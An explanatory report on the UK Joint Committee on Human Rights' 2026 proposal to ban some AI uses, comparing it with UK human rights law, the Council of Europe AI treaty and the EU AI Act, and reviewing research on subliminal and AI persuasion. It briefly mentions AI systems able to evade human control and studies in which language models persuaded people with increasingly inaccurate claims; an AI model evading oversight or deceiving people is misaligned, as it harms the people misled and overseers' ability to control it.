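# AI uses the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights wants banned

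## The committee, its report and the wording of the proposed bans

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law to ban some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) as incompatible with human rights. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), proposes including the bans in a dedicated AI Bill, which would also create a regulator and impose heavier duties on riskier systems.

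The committee named subliminal techniques, which influence people through something they do not consciously perceive, and "emotional inference", which means using software to estimate what a person feels. It also named the inappropriate use of profiling and of biometric data. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural features, such as their face or voice, and can identify that person. The committee said the bans would also cover very powerful AI systems that could escape human control.

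A ban makes a use of AI unlawful whatever its safeguards, whereas most regulation of technology permits a use subject to conditions. The committee's proposals, which are not law, include both bans and conditions. A company or public body would need prior approval to supply or use a high-risk system outside the banned group.

### The committee and its inquiry

The committee has six MPs and six members of the House of Lords. Six members are from Labour, the governing party, including the chair, Alex Sobel MP. The others are three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher (a peer who sits with no party). The committee's remit covers human rights in the UK but excludes individual cases.

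The Joint Committee on Human Rights can demand documents and written evidence, question witnesses, appoint specialist advisers and report to both Houses, but it cannot change the law. A ban needs an Act of Parliament, and a bill of this size has little chance without the government's support, because ministers control most of the timetable in the House of Commons. The committee gave the government two months to respond, but ministers can reject every recommendation. The government had not replied when the two months ran out on 14 November 2026, as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained.

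The committee began its inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law was enough to protect human rights in the UK from the effects of AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, advised it. Lawyers from the legal charity JUSTICE, Garden Court Chambers and the Law Society appeared in December 2025, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). The UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, lists hearings in early 2026 with Google, Microsoft and Meta, and with the regulators for communications, data protection and equality. Another witness was Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safer AI.

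The last witness on that list was Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, who answered questions on 25 February 2026. A new prime minister took office as the inquiry was ending and promoted Narayan in July. He now attends Cabinet as the minister responsible for AI.

The committee agreed the text of its report on 9 September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, an article for the trade news site PPC Land, that ten members attended that meeting and that the report has 233 paragraphs. Its 59 numbered findings consist of 20 formal recommendations to the government and 39 conclusions. The part headed "Prohibitions" starts on page 64 and the next part starts on page 65, so the committee gave at most two pages to the bans, the most drastic measure it proposed. That brevity causes much of the difficulty in working out what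 it wants to ban.

### The wording of the recommendation

Rijo quotes the committee as recommending that the law forbid anyone to use AI for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". The first two items have no qualifier, so the wording, read literally, would ban all emotional inference, including software that someone chooses to run on their own face. For profiling and biometric data, the ban covers only "inappropriate" use. That qualifier is to some degree unavoidable, because banks profile customers to catch fraud and millions of people unlock a phone with a fingerprint, and nobody on the committee proposed to stop either.

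The committee then added a sentence about very powerful AI systems, giving artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence as examples. AGI would match people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary, and superintelligence would far exceed them. The committee used the words "development and provision", so the ban would apply to building and supplying a system, before anyone had put it to a particular use. It would cover systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", in which the committee included "the capacity to evade effective human control".

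This sentence is unclear about which systems it covers and why. It could mean that every AGI is too dangerous to build, or it could cover only those systems that present the risk, in which case a developer who could demonstrate control would be free to go ahead. The committee also introduced the sentence with "this would mean that", as though the ban on very powerful systems followed from something already settled. Presumably it follows from the general principle that the law should forbid whatever is incompatible with human rights. It cannot follow from the bans on named uses, since a rule against subliminal advertising has no bearing on whether a laboratory may build a superintelligence.

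The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), is more tentative. The committee still wrote that the law should prohibit some uses of AI outright, but it introduced its examples as "potential areas for action" and listed only subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data. It left out emotional inference and very powerful systems, so someone who read only the release would not learn that the committee had proposed banning superintelligence. Sobel, quoted in the release, calls for proportionate regulation aimed at the greatest risks and does not mention bans.

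The committee did not explain the omissions in the press release. They don't necessarily mean it changed its mind, since press releases often leave things out. The members formally agreed the report, so it is the better guide to what the committee recommended. In both documents, the committee said that a public consultation should settle the details of what the law prohibits. Its recommendation is therefore firm on the principle that some uses should be unlawful, but the list is a first proposal. A consultation could add or remove items, or limit an item to particular settings.

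A consultation would also have to decide what "inappropriate" means. The nearest thing to a guide is the examples in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' summary of the harms it had heard about. Some systems profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people. Others flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, or scan and recognise faces in public places without consent. The committee did not say that each of these should be banned. The objection differs from one example to the next, and which objection the law adopts makes a large practical difference.

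The committee's wording fits two readings of "inappropriate" that would have very different effects on live facial recognition, in which a camera system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. If the word means "without consent", the police could not use the technology at all, because they do not ask a crowd for permission. If it means "with discriminatory effect", they could keep using it once they had shown that it made no more mistakes with one ethnic group than with another and that they did not aim it at particular communities.

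The summary also mentions sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, but the phrase about banned uses does not. A reader cannot infer the list of bans from the list of harms, or vice versa.

### What "incompatible with human rights" means in UK law

The committee wants these uses of AI banned because it considers them incompatible with human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty among members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. The UK left the EU but remains a party to the Convention. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives most of the Convention's rights effect in domestic law. Under the Act, a public authority such as a police force, council or government department must not act incompatibly with those rights unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice.

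Under the Human Rights Act, courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with a Convention right. Ministers and Parliament then decide what to do. The Human Rights Act binds private companies only when they carry out public functions. An employee whose private employer runs emotion-reading software on staff video calls cannot sue under the Act and would have to rely on data protection, equality or employment law. A ban in an AI Bill could directly bind both the employer and the company that sold the software.

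Convention rights also differ in strength. A few are absolute, which means that no public benefit can justify breaching them. The standard example is Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, even to save lives. Others are qualified, including the right to respect for private and family life (Article 8) and freedom of expression (Article 10). A public authority may interfere with a qualified right if the law allows it and the interference serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and is proportionate to that aim. Under Article 9, the freedom to hold a thought or belief is absolute, but the freedom to manifest a religion or belief is qualified.

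Proportionality is the test of whether an interference goes no further than a legitimate aim requires. British courts usually follow the four questions that the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* in 2013:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim without unacceptably compromising it?
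4. Do the benefits outweigh the effect on people's rights?

Suppose a council wants to stop people dumping rubbish behind a block of flats. It installs cameras that film everyone who enters or leaves the building, day and night, and keeps the footage for a year. Dumping rubbish is an offence and the cameras may well catch offenders, so the council passes the first two questions. It probably fails the third, because a camera pointed at the bins, with footage kept for a week, would work nearly as well.

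Most of the uses on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' list affect private life, which is protected by a qualified right. The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Under the Convention, even unequal treatment can be lawful if it has an objective and reasonable justification. Calling a use "incompatible with human rights" is therefore a stronger claim than it first appears. A court applying the proportionality test looks at one measure, in one place, with its actual safeguards. A legislature that bans a whole category of use judges in advance that no version would pass that test, or that so few would pass that looking for them is not worth the risk.

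If "inappropriate" only means "disproportionate", then for public authorities the ban repeats a rule that the Human Rights Act already imposes, and its benefit is to extend that rule to private companies. To do more, the ban would have to list specific practices that the law forbids without weighing each case. The summary and the press release do not make clear which of these the committee meant.

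### The Framework Convention

Much of the committee's approach matches a newer treaty. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The UK has signed but not ratified the convention, so its obligations are not yet binding. Rijo reports that the committee wants the AI Bill to give the convention full effect.

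Article 16(4), the provision on bans, obliges each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI, where the party considers those uses incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. This requires only an assessment, so a state that seriously considered emotion inference and decided to regulate it without banning it would have complied. The treaty does not list forbidden uses, and ratifying it would not by itself outlaw anything on the committee's list.

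The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty left each state to decide what counts as "incompatible". The Council advised states to consider a ban only where they judge that a use poses an unacceptable risk, and said they may first examine whether any measure could reduce that risk. It also said a ban should come with a review procedure, so that the state can lift it once the risk has fallen or extend it when new unacceptable practices appear, and it stressed public consultation. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but the committee's proposal follows it closely on the test of incompatibility and the consultation on the list.

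Article 16(4) fits the proposed ban on very powerful AI less well, because it concerns uses, while the committee would ban development. The Council of Europe also excluded from the treaty research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory training a superintelligence in private might therefore fall outside the treaty, at least until it began to test the system on or around the public. The treaty lets states protect rights more widely than it requires, so the UK could still ban such work on its own initiative.

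The treaty also exempts some state activities. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. If the AI Bill only implemented the treaty, the intelligence agencies could profile people or analyse their faces for national security purposes without the government ever having to assess whether a ban was needed.

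The treaty obliges states to apply the human rights they already recognise to AI, at every stage from design to retirement, but creates no new rights. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an academic article, argues that the treaty's principles, among them human dignity, individual autonomy and transparency, can guide how human rights standards are interpreted as they develop. Limiting AI this way would be slower than a statutory ban and would depend on which cases reached the courts.

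### The EU AI Act

The best-known list of banned AI practices is in the EU's 2024 AI Act. The UK had already left the EU when the Act was adopted, so it has never been part of UK domestic law, but British companies must comply with it when they supply AI systems in the EU. The Act sorts AI by risk and forbids the practices in the highest category. Providers may supply high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, if they meet requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and most AI faces few or no new obligations. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models that developers use to build many different products. Article 5 lists the forbidden practices. As adopted, it had eight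 entries, including certain subliminal and manipulative techniques, emotion inference in workplaces and schools, and some uses of profiling and biometric data, nearly all with detailed conditions or exceptions. The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission published guidelines explaining them with worked examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what Article 5 means. The EU's decision on joining the Framework Convention, as reproduced by EU Monitor, names the AI Act as the main means of implementing that treaty, together with other relevant EU law. The UK committee called the Act a possible "point of departure", but according to Rijo it did so when discussing the duties of care that developers and users of high-risk systems should owe. The committee's own list of bans only partly overlaps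 with Article 5.

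## Why the committee wants bans as well as regulation

Most of the committee's reasoning supports stricter regulation of AI, and only part of it supports bans. The committee argued that AI systems are hard to understand, affect people who do not know about them, and can cause harm faster than the law can put it right. Those are good reasons to make companies do more before they release a system, but justifying a ban also requires a reason to think that no amount of preparation would be enough.

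### The argument for acting earlier

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its summary by saying that it is often unclear why an AI system produced one result and not another. People are also often unaware that an AI system has affected them. A job applicant who receives a rejection email cannot tell whether a manager read the application or a program scored it, and applicants who don't know a program was used won't complain about it.

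The committee then pointed to scale and speed. A prejudiced manager can harm only one firm's applicants, but a faulty screening program bought by two hundred firms may turn away the same kinds of applicant at all of them within a week.

Anyone who does find out still has to prove the harm and pay for the case. Ravi Naik, a solicitor who brings cases about data and algorithms, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in July 2025 that suing a private company to uphold one's rights can cost a seven-figure sum. Naik sometimes has to tell people with strong claims that they cannot afford to go ahead, even if Naik's firm works for free, because they need to worry about costs other than its fees.

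The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK laws apply to AI mainly at deployment, when an organisation starts to use a system, so responsibility rests with that organisation and not the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release if they think the risk is unacceptable. The government's AI Security Institute examines some models before release, but it has no statutory power and relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

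The committee also objected that large developers can too easily pass liability on to their customers. A small recruitment agency that buys a screening program probably cannot inspect the data behind it, yet the agency may well be the one sued if the program discriminates. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

### From stricter rules to a ban

Taken one at a time, most of these points support something milder than a ban. If people do not know that a system is judging them, the law can require that they be told, as the committee proposed. If nobody can explain a system's results, the law can require an explanation wherever a decision matters. Parliament can also move liability from the agency to the developer and give a regulator the power to test systems.

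Scale, speed and late remedies are stronger reasons for a ban, because they count against waiting for harm and compensating people afterwards. They show that the present law acts too late, but requiring a regulator to approve systems before release would also fix that. To justify a ban, the committee therefore has to show that it is better than prior approval, which is much harder than showing that it is better than the present law.

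One argument for a ban is that the purpose itself violates a right, so better engineering does not help. Suppose a government wants software that identifies members of a religious minority so that the police can watch them. Making the software more accurate would make the violation worse. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a group that works on civic freedoms, made this argument before the inquiry began. Its *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021) argued that the precautionary principle supports a ban where the consequences are "inherently incompatible with human rights", a phrase close to the UK committee's own.

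A regulator can also approve a harmful use by mistake, since the company that wants permission holds most of the evidence and the regulator may be short of staff. If nearly every version of a use is harmful, it may be better to ban them all and lose the few good ones than to risk approving bad ones. The committee did not make this argument in its summary or press release, although its complaints about weak and scattered regulators would support it.

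David Leslie, a professor at Queen Mary University of London whose team led the writing of a Council of Europe method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, offered a way to compare uses. Leslie told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that human rights specialists usually judge a risk on four variables:

- scale, meaning how serious the harm is
- scope, meaning how many people it affects, for how long, and whether marginalised groups are especially exposed
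- remediability, meaning whether those affected can be restored to their earlier position
- probability, meaning how likely the harm is.

A program whose mistakes can't be undone deserves stricter treatment than one whose mistakes can be, even if it makes fewer of them. If a program wrongly cancels a parking permit, the council can reinstate the permit and refund the fine, but if a program leads to a wrongful arrest, nobody can give the person back the night in a cell.

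These variables can be used to rank uses, but they don't set the point at which a use should be banned rather than regulated. Leslie said how to weigh them against one another was a matter for public debate. That fits the committee's plan to consult on the list of bans, but it also means the list can't be derived from the general argument alone.

### How the tiers would work

The committee wants the AI Bill to classify systems by risk and set stricter requirements for riskier ones. Rijo reports that the committee's examples of low-risk uses were planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. The Act would contain broad principles, and the detail would go in codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

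High-risk systems would have to meet two main requirements. First, everyone who designs, develops or deploys one would have to carry out due diligence, which means looking for risks to human rights and taking the steps needed to prevent unacceptable ones. How much each had to do would depend on their role and the gravity of the risk. Second, the system would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. At present a company can usually release a product and be held accountable for it later. With prior approval, it would have to justify the product before release, so a delay would hurt the company instead of the public.

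A single recruitment product, for example, can pass through every tier as its developer adds features. At first it might only book interviews, which is a simple administrative task, so the duties would be light.

The company then adds a feature that ranks applicants by their CVs. The UK would probably treat this as high-risk, because it affects who gets work and the EU already classes many such tools that way. As part of its due diligence, the developer would have to check how well the ranking works for different groups. Leslie described a system that is 80% accurate overall but 98% accurate for one group and only 40% for another. Those figures are possible if about 69% of applicants belong to the favoured group, and a developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss the problem. A regulator could refuse approval until the developer had fixed it.

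An employer who bought the software would have duties too. It would have to tell applicants about the ranking and explain what it was for. It should also check the results on its own applicants, who may differ from those in the developer's tests. A recruiter's sign-off might not be enough, for example if the recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in ten minutes, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement.

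Next the company adds a feature that scores each applicant's enthusiasm from their face and voice in video interviews. This is emotional inference, which the law would ban under the committee's literal wording. The ban would apply even if the developer proved that the feature worked equally well for every group, or if every applicant agreed to its use.

Finally, the company offers to estimate from social media posts whether an applicant is likely to have children soon. This is profiling, so the ban would apply only if it were "inappropriate". It is hard to imagine a definition of that word that would exclude this feature. An employer who rejected women on that basis could already face a discrimination claim, but only if an applicant found out and sued. A ban could apply to the company selling the feature before any applicant was rejected.

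AI uses in the top tier would be banned, while those in the tier below would need permission, so companies would have a strong incentive to describe their products in whatever way kept them out of the top tier. The company in this example might relabel its enthusiasm score as a measure of "communication style", and the regulator would have to judge the software by what it did rather than what it was called.

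In 2021, ECNL raised a different objection to tiers, arguing that regulation should depend on the results of a human rights impact assessment, not on the risk classification. An assessment examines a particular system and the people it will affect, whereas a tier depends on the system's category, so two CV-ranking programs would be in the same tier even if one were far more dangerous. The committee's due diligence duty would partly address this for high-risk systems, but nobody would assess a system in a banned category, because the result could not change anything.

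### What witnesses said about red lines

The committee's first witnesses gave more support to early regulation than to bans. At the end of the July 2025 hearing, the chair asked Leslie and Naik what an AI Bill should contain. Leslie wanted transparency, accountability and a requirement to assess risks before release, arguing that controlling AI only after release would never address the causes of the harm. Naik wanted cheaper ways to get redress, and neither witness asked for a list of banned uses.

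Naik also asked for "red lines", but meant a clear boundary between what the law counts as AI and what it does not. Leslie used the phrase to refer to limits that some places have put on live facial recognition. Counting every mention of "red lines" in the transcript could therefore easily overstate the support for bans.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, had earlier asked Naik's firm how to regulate AI in the UK. The firm suggested working through four hypothetical uses of AI instead, to see where the law would protect people. Naik showed the committee the resulting table, in which green meant good protection and red meant poor, and there was "a lot of red here and not much green". The institute made 18 recommendations, and Naik picked out four:

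- an ombudsman to handle complaints about AI
- a way for existing regulators to apply common principles together, for which Naik suggested a statutory basis like the one in the EU
- powers for regulators to deal with developers before release
- compulsory reporting by the developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products.

All four would strengthen regulation, and none is a ban.

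Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that experts told the committee in October 2025 that the government's approach would not cope with harms that spread so easily. In a transcript published by the UK Parliament, another witness complained that ministers had described their promised bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT. The UK Parliament transcript of a hearing with experts from the legal and justice sector lists its subject as the liability and accountability of AI systems, which matter most for uses that the law permits.

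Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators warned in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not deal with the harms of AI, and called for closer cooperation and more funding. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none of them deals only with AI. A ban would not increase their funding, but a well-drafted one could be cheaper to enforce than a set of conditions, because the regulator would have to prove only that a company did the forbidden thing, not that its safeguards were inadequate.

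Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology executives called international regulation essential for the safety problems of advanced AI. They have a point about the most powerful models, because a company could build those in another country. The argument is much weaker for an employer in Leeds that wants to score job applicants, because Parliament can regulate that employer without other countries' agreement.

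In its written submission, the campaign group Privacy International (2025) harshly criticised the UK's introduction of AI, saying that in more than 30 years it had never seen a technology deployed in the country with "this level of abandon" and that the government had missed many chances to create a legal basis for its use. Its main recommendations, set out in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, were for the committee to treat AI like any other technology that must comply with human rights law and to pay attention to where people use it and whom it affects, rather than to call for a list of bans. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), ECNL urged the government to ratify the Framework Convention promptly, which would oblige ministers to consider bans without requiring any.

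### The case against bans

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, put the government's case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. He did not think AI needed its own body of law, according to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said existing legislation does not distinguish AI from other statistical methods such as linear regression, which fits a line to data. An employer that discriminates is liable whatever software it used. Regulators mostly check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies.

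Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. The minister said the AI Security Institute already worked with large developers before release, and saw no reason to think legal powers would improve its access to their models.

Law that applies regardless of the type of technology has a real advantage. In 2024 it emerged that an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions was using to look for benefit fraud produced discriminatory results. Asked about it, Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or only a linear regression. The distinction does not matter under equality law, because the claimant suffers the same treatment either way. But if an AI Bill banned some kinds of profiling by AI, and its definition of AI left out simple regressions, a department could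 carry on profiling with a simpler program.

But the same case weakens the minister's position on enforcement. The department already had a legal duty to consider equality, and Lord Murray, a Conservative member, pointed out that challenges by campaign groups had brought the problem to the government's attention. Leslie had told the committee that the failure to enforce existing law was one of the scandals of recent years. Both sides' arguments depend on enforcement, because a ban would be no better than the existing duty if nobody enforced it.

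The claim that existing law is enough also depends on someone having checked it for gaps. The Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole. The government had found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and was seeking powers to close that gap. Chakrabarti raised another gap, which is that the Human Rights Act does not apply to most private companies. Narayan replied that equality law does apply to them, particularly in employment, but equality law does not protect every right. Chakrabarti added that none of the three regulators who had appeared before the committee could declare a new AI product unfit for use.

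The committee's argument is strongest on whether the law leaves gaps. It had asked that question and concluded that the law was "patchy and confused", while the minister could not point to a comparable survey that found otherwise. This justifies new legislation but does not show that the legislation should include bans.

Another objection is that bans become outdated. Naik gave the example of software that reads printed text, which experts once regarded as textbook AI and now hardly count as AI. A list that Parliament wrote this year could soon forbid uses that had become harmless and miss uses that nobody had thought of. Narayan made a related point about the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the limits on automated decisions about people. The minister did not think it was right to be "prescribing on the face of legislation" where organisations may use a new technology. The government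 preferred to give people rights to know about an automated decision, contest it and have a person intervene.

The committee would keep the Act general and leave the detail to codes of practice. This works well for due diligence, because a new test can be added to a code as soon as someone invents it. It works less well for bans, because companies need to know in advance what is illegal, and a regulator that could extend a ban by rewriting a code would be creating new prohibitions without a vote in Parliament. But if changing the list of bans required another Act, the list would go out of date. A reasonable compromise would be for Parliament to let ministers amend the list by regulations that both Houses had to approve. The committee's summary and press release include no procedure for reviewing the bans.

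Some opponents of bans would say that harm depends on context. If a program predicts who will fall behind on rent, a council could use it to offer a family advice before they get into debt, and a landlord could use it to turn them away. Banning the program would prevent both uses. Privacy International's emphasis on context supports this argument, though the group wants much stronger regulation than the government does.

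This is a good argument only against broad bans, since Parliament could forbid landlords to reject tenants on the basis of such a prediction without restricting the council. The committee considered context when it limited two of its bans to "inappropriate" uses, but it did not explain in its summary or press release why the bans on subliminal techniques and emotional inference have no such limit.

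Another worry is the cost to business, since a ban removes a product from the market altogether. The committee answered that its proposals need not hold back growth where companies can use AI safely, and that low-risk systems should face few demands. Naik went further and argued that good regulation can help firms, citing Apple's decision to market its products on privacy. These answers are persuasive about regulation in general, but they don't address the loss to a company whose only product is banned.

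In practice the government does not reject every absolute rule. Narayan told the committee that the government had singled out the ability of AI models to create child sexual abuse material, and had introduced a distinct criminal liability for developers of such models. The minister also said that a planned scheme for testing AI under relaxed regulations should not compromise human rights, workers' rights or intellectual property. So the dispute is mostly about which uses are bad enough to deserve an absolute rule, and who should decide.

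Chakrabarti asked the minister, Narayan, whether there were areas of life in which decisions about people should not be automated. Narayan said that data protection law allows automated decisions only where they are proportionate and fair, and that they were unlikely to meet that test in a number of areas, but did not name the areas. If the minister is right, a ban in those areas would stop few lawful uses, and it would save people from having to prove in each case that the decision failed the test.

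## Subliminal techniques

Subliminal techniques come first in the committee's list of uses to ban. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) uses two thresholds to explain what psychologists mean by "subliminal". A sound or image passes the lower threshold when it is strong enough to change behaviour, and the higher one when the person becomes aware of it. A subliminal message falls between the two. Examples might be a word shown on a screen for a fiftieth of a second, or a voice under loud music.

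Most manipulation is visible to the people it targets. A website may put "accept" on a bright green button and "reject" behind three menus, which designers call a dark pattern. Visitors can see both but may not realise that the layout is steering them. In tailored persuasion, a company fits the message to what it knows about the recipient. Bermúdez and colleagues describe an experiment on Facebook in which a make-up retailer showed one slogan to people software had classed as extroverts and a quieter one to likely introverts. The matched adverts led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, though other researchers have questioned the method. Recipients could read the advert but couldn't tell why they had received that version.

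### Whether subliminal messages change behaviour

Subliminal messaging became famous through a hoax. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola in a cinema by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for the audience to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data for the result to be meaningful, and nobody has replicated it.

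Later experiments found effects, but only in narrow conditions. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the name of an iced tea at students for 23 milliseconds at a time while they did an unrelated task. A control group saw scrambled letters. In both of the paper's experiments, the brand name made students more likely to choose the iced tea afterwards, but only if they were already thirsty. The experiments had 61 and 105 participants, which leaves plenty of room for error.

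More ambitious claims have little experimental support. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) gave 237 volunteers commercial tapes with hidden messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-esteem. About half the volunteers unknowingly received a tape with the wrong label. After a month of listening, the volunteers showed neither benefit from the hidden messages. More than a third nevertheless believed they had improved in whatever the label promised, so the label affected their beliefs more than the hidden messages did.

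Trappey (1996) pooled 23 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* and found a correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and what people chose, which accounts for roughly a third of one per cent of the variation in their choices. Bermúdez and colleagues reach a similar view of the research, reporting that effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second and seem to trigger only actions a person already intends. The iced tea experiments suggest that some effects last a little longer.

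AI might improve on this record, since a system could try thousands of variations and adjust the timing to each viewer's eyesight. But it would be optimising a very weak effect, and a company with that much data about its customers could probably do better with adverts they can see. A ban on strictly subliminal messages would therefore prevent little harm. It would also have little downside, although a few uses may be beneficial. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a study in which drivers received information about energy use through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. They drove more economically, including those who said they had not noticed the vibrations.

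### Persuasion by AI models

The evidence that AI can persuade people openly is much better. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and measured how far a conversation moved people's opinions. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. The most effective models worked mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

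*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger role for tailoring. In the experiment, 900 people debated online against either a person or GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than against a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. The two studies used different formats and models, so they don't settle how much tailoring matters. All of those models are now old.

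Almost nothing in these experiments was subliminal. Participants read every word, and in the debates about three quarters of those facing GPT-4 correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI. But they could fail to notice that a claim was false, or that the model had picked an argument to suit them. A strict ban on subliminal techniques would cover neither the unnoticed false claims, which are deception, nor the unnoticed tailoring, which is closer to the Facebook adverts.

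### The rights at stake

Manipulation of this kind could affect two Convention rights. One is the absolute freedom of thought in Article 9. If a hidden message violates it, that would be a strong reason to ban the technique rather than set conditions on its use. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued in a 2021 report that freedom of thought protects people from having their thoughts impermissibly altered. It is hard to say which alterations are impermissible, because teachers and advertisers also alter people's thoughts, and the European Court of Human Rights has decided few cases that would help to draw the line. It is also hard to argue that a message violates freedom of thought if it only makes someone slightly more likely to choose iced tea.

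The other right, to private life under Article 8, is easier to apply because it protects psychological integrity and personal autonomy, as well as the personal data that a company needs for tailoring. But it is a qualified right, so an anti-smoking campaign with hidden messages might have a reasonable defence under Article 8 and none under Article 9.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act banned only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament then widened the ban to include purposefully manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The resulting Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who supplies or uses an AI system, but only if several conditions are all met. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the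 fullest account of these conditions.

The system must first use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to register and speech masked by other sounds. It also lists misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that the user misses another, although this differs from the psychologists' definition. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting biases. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice. Nobody has to intend the manipulation or deception, because a system can learn such behaviour in training. A model that merely gets facts wrong will usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

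The technique must also materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that as its objective. A slight influence is not enough. The Commission borrows from consumer law and asks how an average member of the targeted group would react, but it lets regulators look at a particular person when the system closely tailors its messages.

The distortion must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission takes an informed decision to mean one made with an understanding of the options, their risks and, where relevant, how the system may be affecting the choice. Ordinary persuasion remains lawful. For example, a shop can recommend products based on past purchases if it is open about this and gives customers some control.

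Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on someone other than the user. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum treats as a separate condition. The Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

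Because of the harm condition, many subliminal techniques are legal under Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses them to help people stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the chatbot is unlikely to do them significant harm, so the ban does not apply. It also does not apply to a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques openly and with the user's free consent. The UK committee's wording, taken literally, would ban both products.

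### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) is a separate ban, which the committee did not name, that concerns the target of the influence rather than the technique. It prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators don't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to make one.

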